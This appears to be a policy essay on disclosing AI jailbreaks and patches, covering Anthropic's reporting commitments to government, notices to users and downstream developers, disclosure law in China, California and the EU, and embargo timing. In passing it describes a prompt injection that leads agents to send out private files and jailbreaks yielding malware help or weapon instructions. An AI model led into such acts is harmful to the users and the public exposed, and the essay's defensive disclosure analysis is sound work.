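Anthropic made four commitments when the export controls ended in June 2026. It would give government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, tell the government about them and share the safeguards it built in response. It would set up teams and provide computing capacity for joint research. It would also work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

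The second commitment addresses a gap in the laws because it applies to jailbreaks that have not yet harmed anyone. It also goes further than the Chinese audit because new safeguards are shared so that others can test them independently. Officials could therefore find out whether a repair works instead of just reading that somebody made one. Anthropic also promised to show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and to take part in a software vulnerability clearinghouse established by a presidential order of 2 June.

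The commitments contain no deadlines, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant". A dispute over severity like the one in June could happen again, but over whether Anthropic should have reported a jailbreak at all. Anthropic's severity scale would help if the final version linked each level to a reporting deadline. The commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them because the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it didn't. Other developers made no such promises in June, and Anthropic argued that the rules should become law and apply equally to all developers.

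### What to tell users about a patch

Users most need to hear about a problem when they can do something about it. If a prompt injection made agents send out private files, the victims may have to change passwords, check what their agent did and warn other people whose messages were in the files. The provider should tell them as soon as it has contained the attack, without waiting for a full repair. An ordinary user can do very little about a jailbreak that helps someone else write malware, so the provider can wait to tell users until the patch is ready.

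Companies that build products on the model also need to know about the patch, because it may change how their products behave. A useful notice includes the affected versions and dates, the kind of failure, how often it still happens in tests, and the known side effects. Anthropic's announcement about Fable 5 covered much of this, including the new classifier's success rate and its side effects on coding. But it omitted the number of attempts the success rate was based on, so outside researchers could not judge the repair for themselves.

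Few of these disclosures are compulsory. GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to publish their service's limitations, and the Interim Measures require them to tell complainants the outcome of their complaints. The standard's clearest duty to notify users about repairs applies to models on phones and other devices. When a major update is available, the provider must repeatedly remind users who have gone a long time without updating. In the EU, a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if the model's provider breaks certain duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

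### Disclosure and copycat attacks

A detailed notice can also help attackers. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak would let unskilled people try it on other models and try slight variations on the patched one. If the provider has published the model's weights, attackers can keep using the unpatched copy. These are good reasons to delay publishing the technique, but much weaker reasons to hide the existence of a patch. Attackers who already have the technique will notice the patch when their prompts stop working, so hiding it mostly keeps the news from users and other developers.

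Incident reports submitted to California officials under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The summary could reveal that a certain kind of failure is becoming common, but it will come too late to warn anyone about a particular jailbreak and won't show which company was slow to fix one.

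In China, researchers who release vulnerabilities to the public without authorisation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, according to Latham & Watkins. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a vulnerability under that law, so a researcher who finds one may tell only the model's provider, even if the same technique works on other companies' models.

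The software industry's embargo on vulnerability details would work for most jailbreaks if providers adjusted its length. Other developers whose models may be vulnerable should get the full technique at once, because they need it to test their models. Outside researchers can wait until those developers have had time to respond, but then need enough detail to check the patch, including the test results and some of the prompts that used to work. A few months may be too long for a jailbreak that a provider can block in a day and too short for one that yields instructions for a biological weapon. In the weapon case, the provider could publish the success rates and never release the prompts. If the technique is already on a public forum, an embargo protects nobody, and the provider should immediately warn every developer it can reach.
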